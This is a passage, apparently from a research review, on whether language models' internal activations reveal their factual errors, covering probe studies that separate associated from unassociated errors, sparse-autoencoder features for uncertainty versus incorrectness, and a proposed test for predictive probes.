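Some errors are hard to detect even before the model has answered. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors caused by not knowing about a person from errors caused by a real association. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the city is strongly associated with him, although he was born in Honolulu.

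In one study, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed 12,293 prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is". For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

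The table shows how well several signals separated LLaMA's right answers from each of two kinds of error. Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for each kind.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe, attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe, end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
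| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The three probes are predictive because they use only the prompt. The usual way of reporting results would hide their weakness. A probe that matched both scores at the end of the prompt would have an AUROC of about 0.89 on LLaMA's natural mixture of errors, because unassociated errors are five times as common as associated ones. Associated errors were more common for well-known people, making up 14 percent of answers about the most popular third of subjects and 1 percent of answers about the least popular third.

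This result comes partly from how Cheang and colleagues sort errors. Blocking the name changes the output most when the model had concentrated its probability on a few answers linked to that name. Associated errors are therefore partly selected for high confidence, so answer probability unsurprisingly fails to detect them. The probe at the end of the prompt still did better than chance, which suggests that it used something besides confidence and popularity. That may only have been the type of question if, for example, the model was more often right about birth dates than about parents.

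A training experiment by Cheang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained LLaMA to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated errors while still answering prompts it had answered correctly. It then refused 82 percent of new prompts of the first kind. It refused only 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors, close to its rate of about 30 percent for prompts it had answered correctly. Training it directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for new ones to only 33 percent.

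### Separate features for uncertainty and error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for a signal of error among answers that were equally confident. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities that the model gave the four options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all four are equally likely. The quarter of questions with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain.

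Patel and colleagues then compared the activity of sparse-autoencoder features. In Llama-3.1-8B, 700 "pure uncertainty" features were more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones. Another 255 "pure incorrectness" features were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones, and 102 "confounded" features met both conditions.

Suppressing a single uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points, while suppressing an incorrectness feature usually changed almost nothing. Suppressing 55 confounded features together made the model much more confident, reducing entropy from 0.82 to 0.21, but raised accuracy only from 61.9 to 63.0 percent.

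Just three confounded features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, close to the 0.805 for entropy. The incorrectness features performed near chance. The features that best predicted errors in this experiment also tracked uncertainty, so they would probably miss many confident mistakes.

The evidence against a separate error signal is weaker than the category names suggest. When Patel and colleagues divided the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5 percent of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that category. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the 255 may be chance findings. The near-chance score covers all questions, including uncertain ones, so it doesn't measure how well the features separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones.

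### The same test for a predictive probe

Lu's paired design doesn't work for a predictive probe. The right and wrong answers to each question share one activation, so the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers is exactly zero.

A predictive version would need one greedy answer per question. The researcher would grade each answer, ask the model whether it was correct, and sort the questions into Lu's four types. They would then train the probe on an ordinary set of questions and test it on new ones where judgement and correctness disagreed. If the probe gave higher scores to questions where the model answered correctly but then judged its answer wrong, it would be tracking something closer to correctness. If it gave higher scores to questions where the model accepted its own wrong answer, it would be predicting the model's confidence. An overall score near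 0.5 would be harder to interpret, because the later judgement may depend on details of the answer that the probe can't predict.

Question difficulty would again be a problem. The wrong answers a model accepts, such as Mistral's wrong birth year for A. A. Milne, may mostly concern famous subjects, and the right answers it rejects may mostly concern obscure ones. A probe that detected only fame would then fail in the same way as one that detected confidence. The researcher could reduce this problem by matching the two groups on the subjects' popularity and on how often other models answer the questions correctly.

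The control in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* is a partial version of this test. A probe used Gemma 4's activations at the last token of the question, before the model had answered. Its AUROC was 0.68 for predicting whether the model would later abstain or stand by its answer, but only 0.53 for predicting whether the answer would be correct. The questions were difficult and had four options, so lucky guesses probably made correctness harder to predict than in open-ended trivia.

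If predictive and answer probes detect only the model's confidence, both should fail on confident errors. They would give the same score to a right answer and a wrong one held with equal confidence, even if the probe read the finished answer. The "I don't know" replies at the low end of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' predictive direction are consistent with that direction tracking confidence.

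A probe trained on graded answers doesn't have to rely on the model's confidence. If a model is often confidently wrong about one recognisable type of question, the probe can learn to give that type a low score. Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 associated errors and 1,000 right answers, which gave them a good opportunity to learn such patterns, but the best AUROC was only 0.69.
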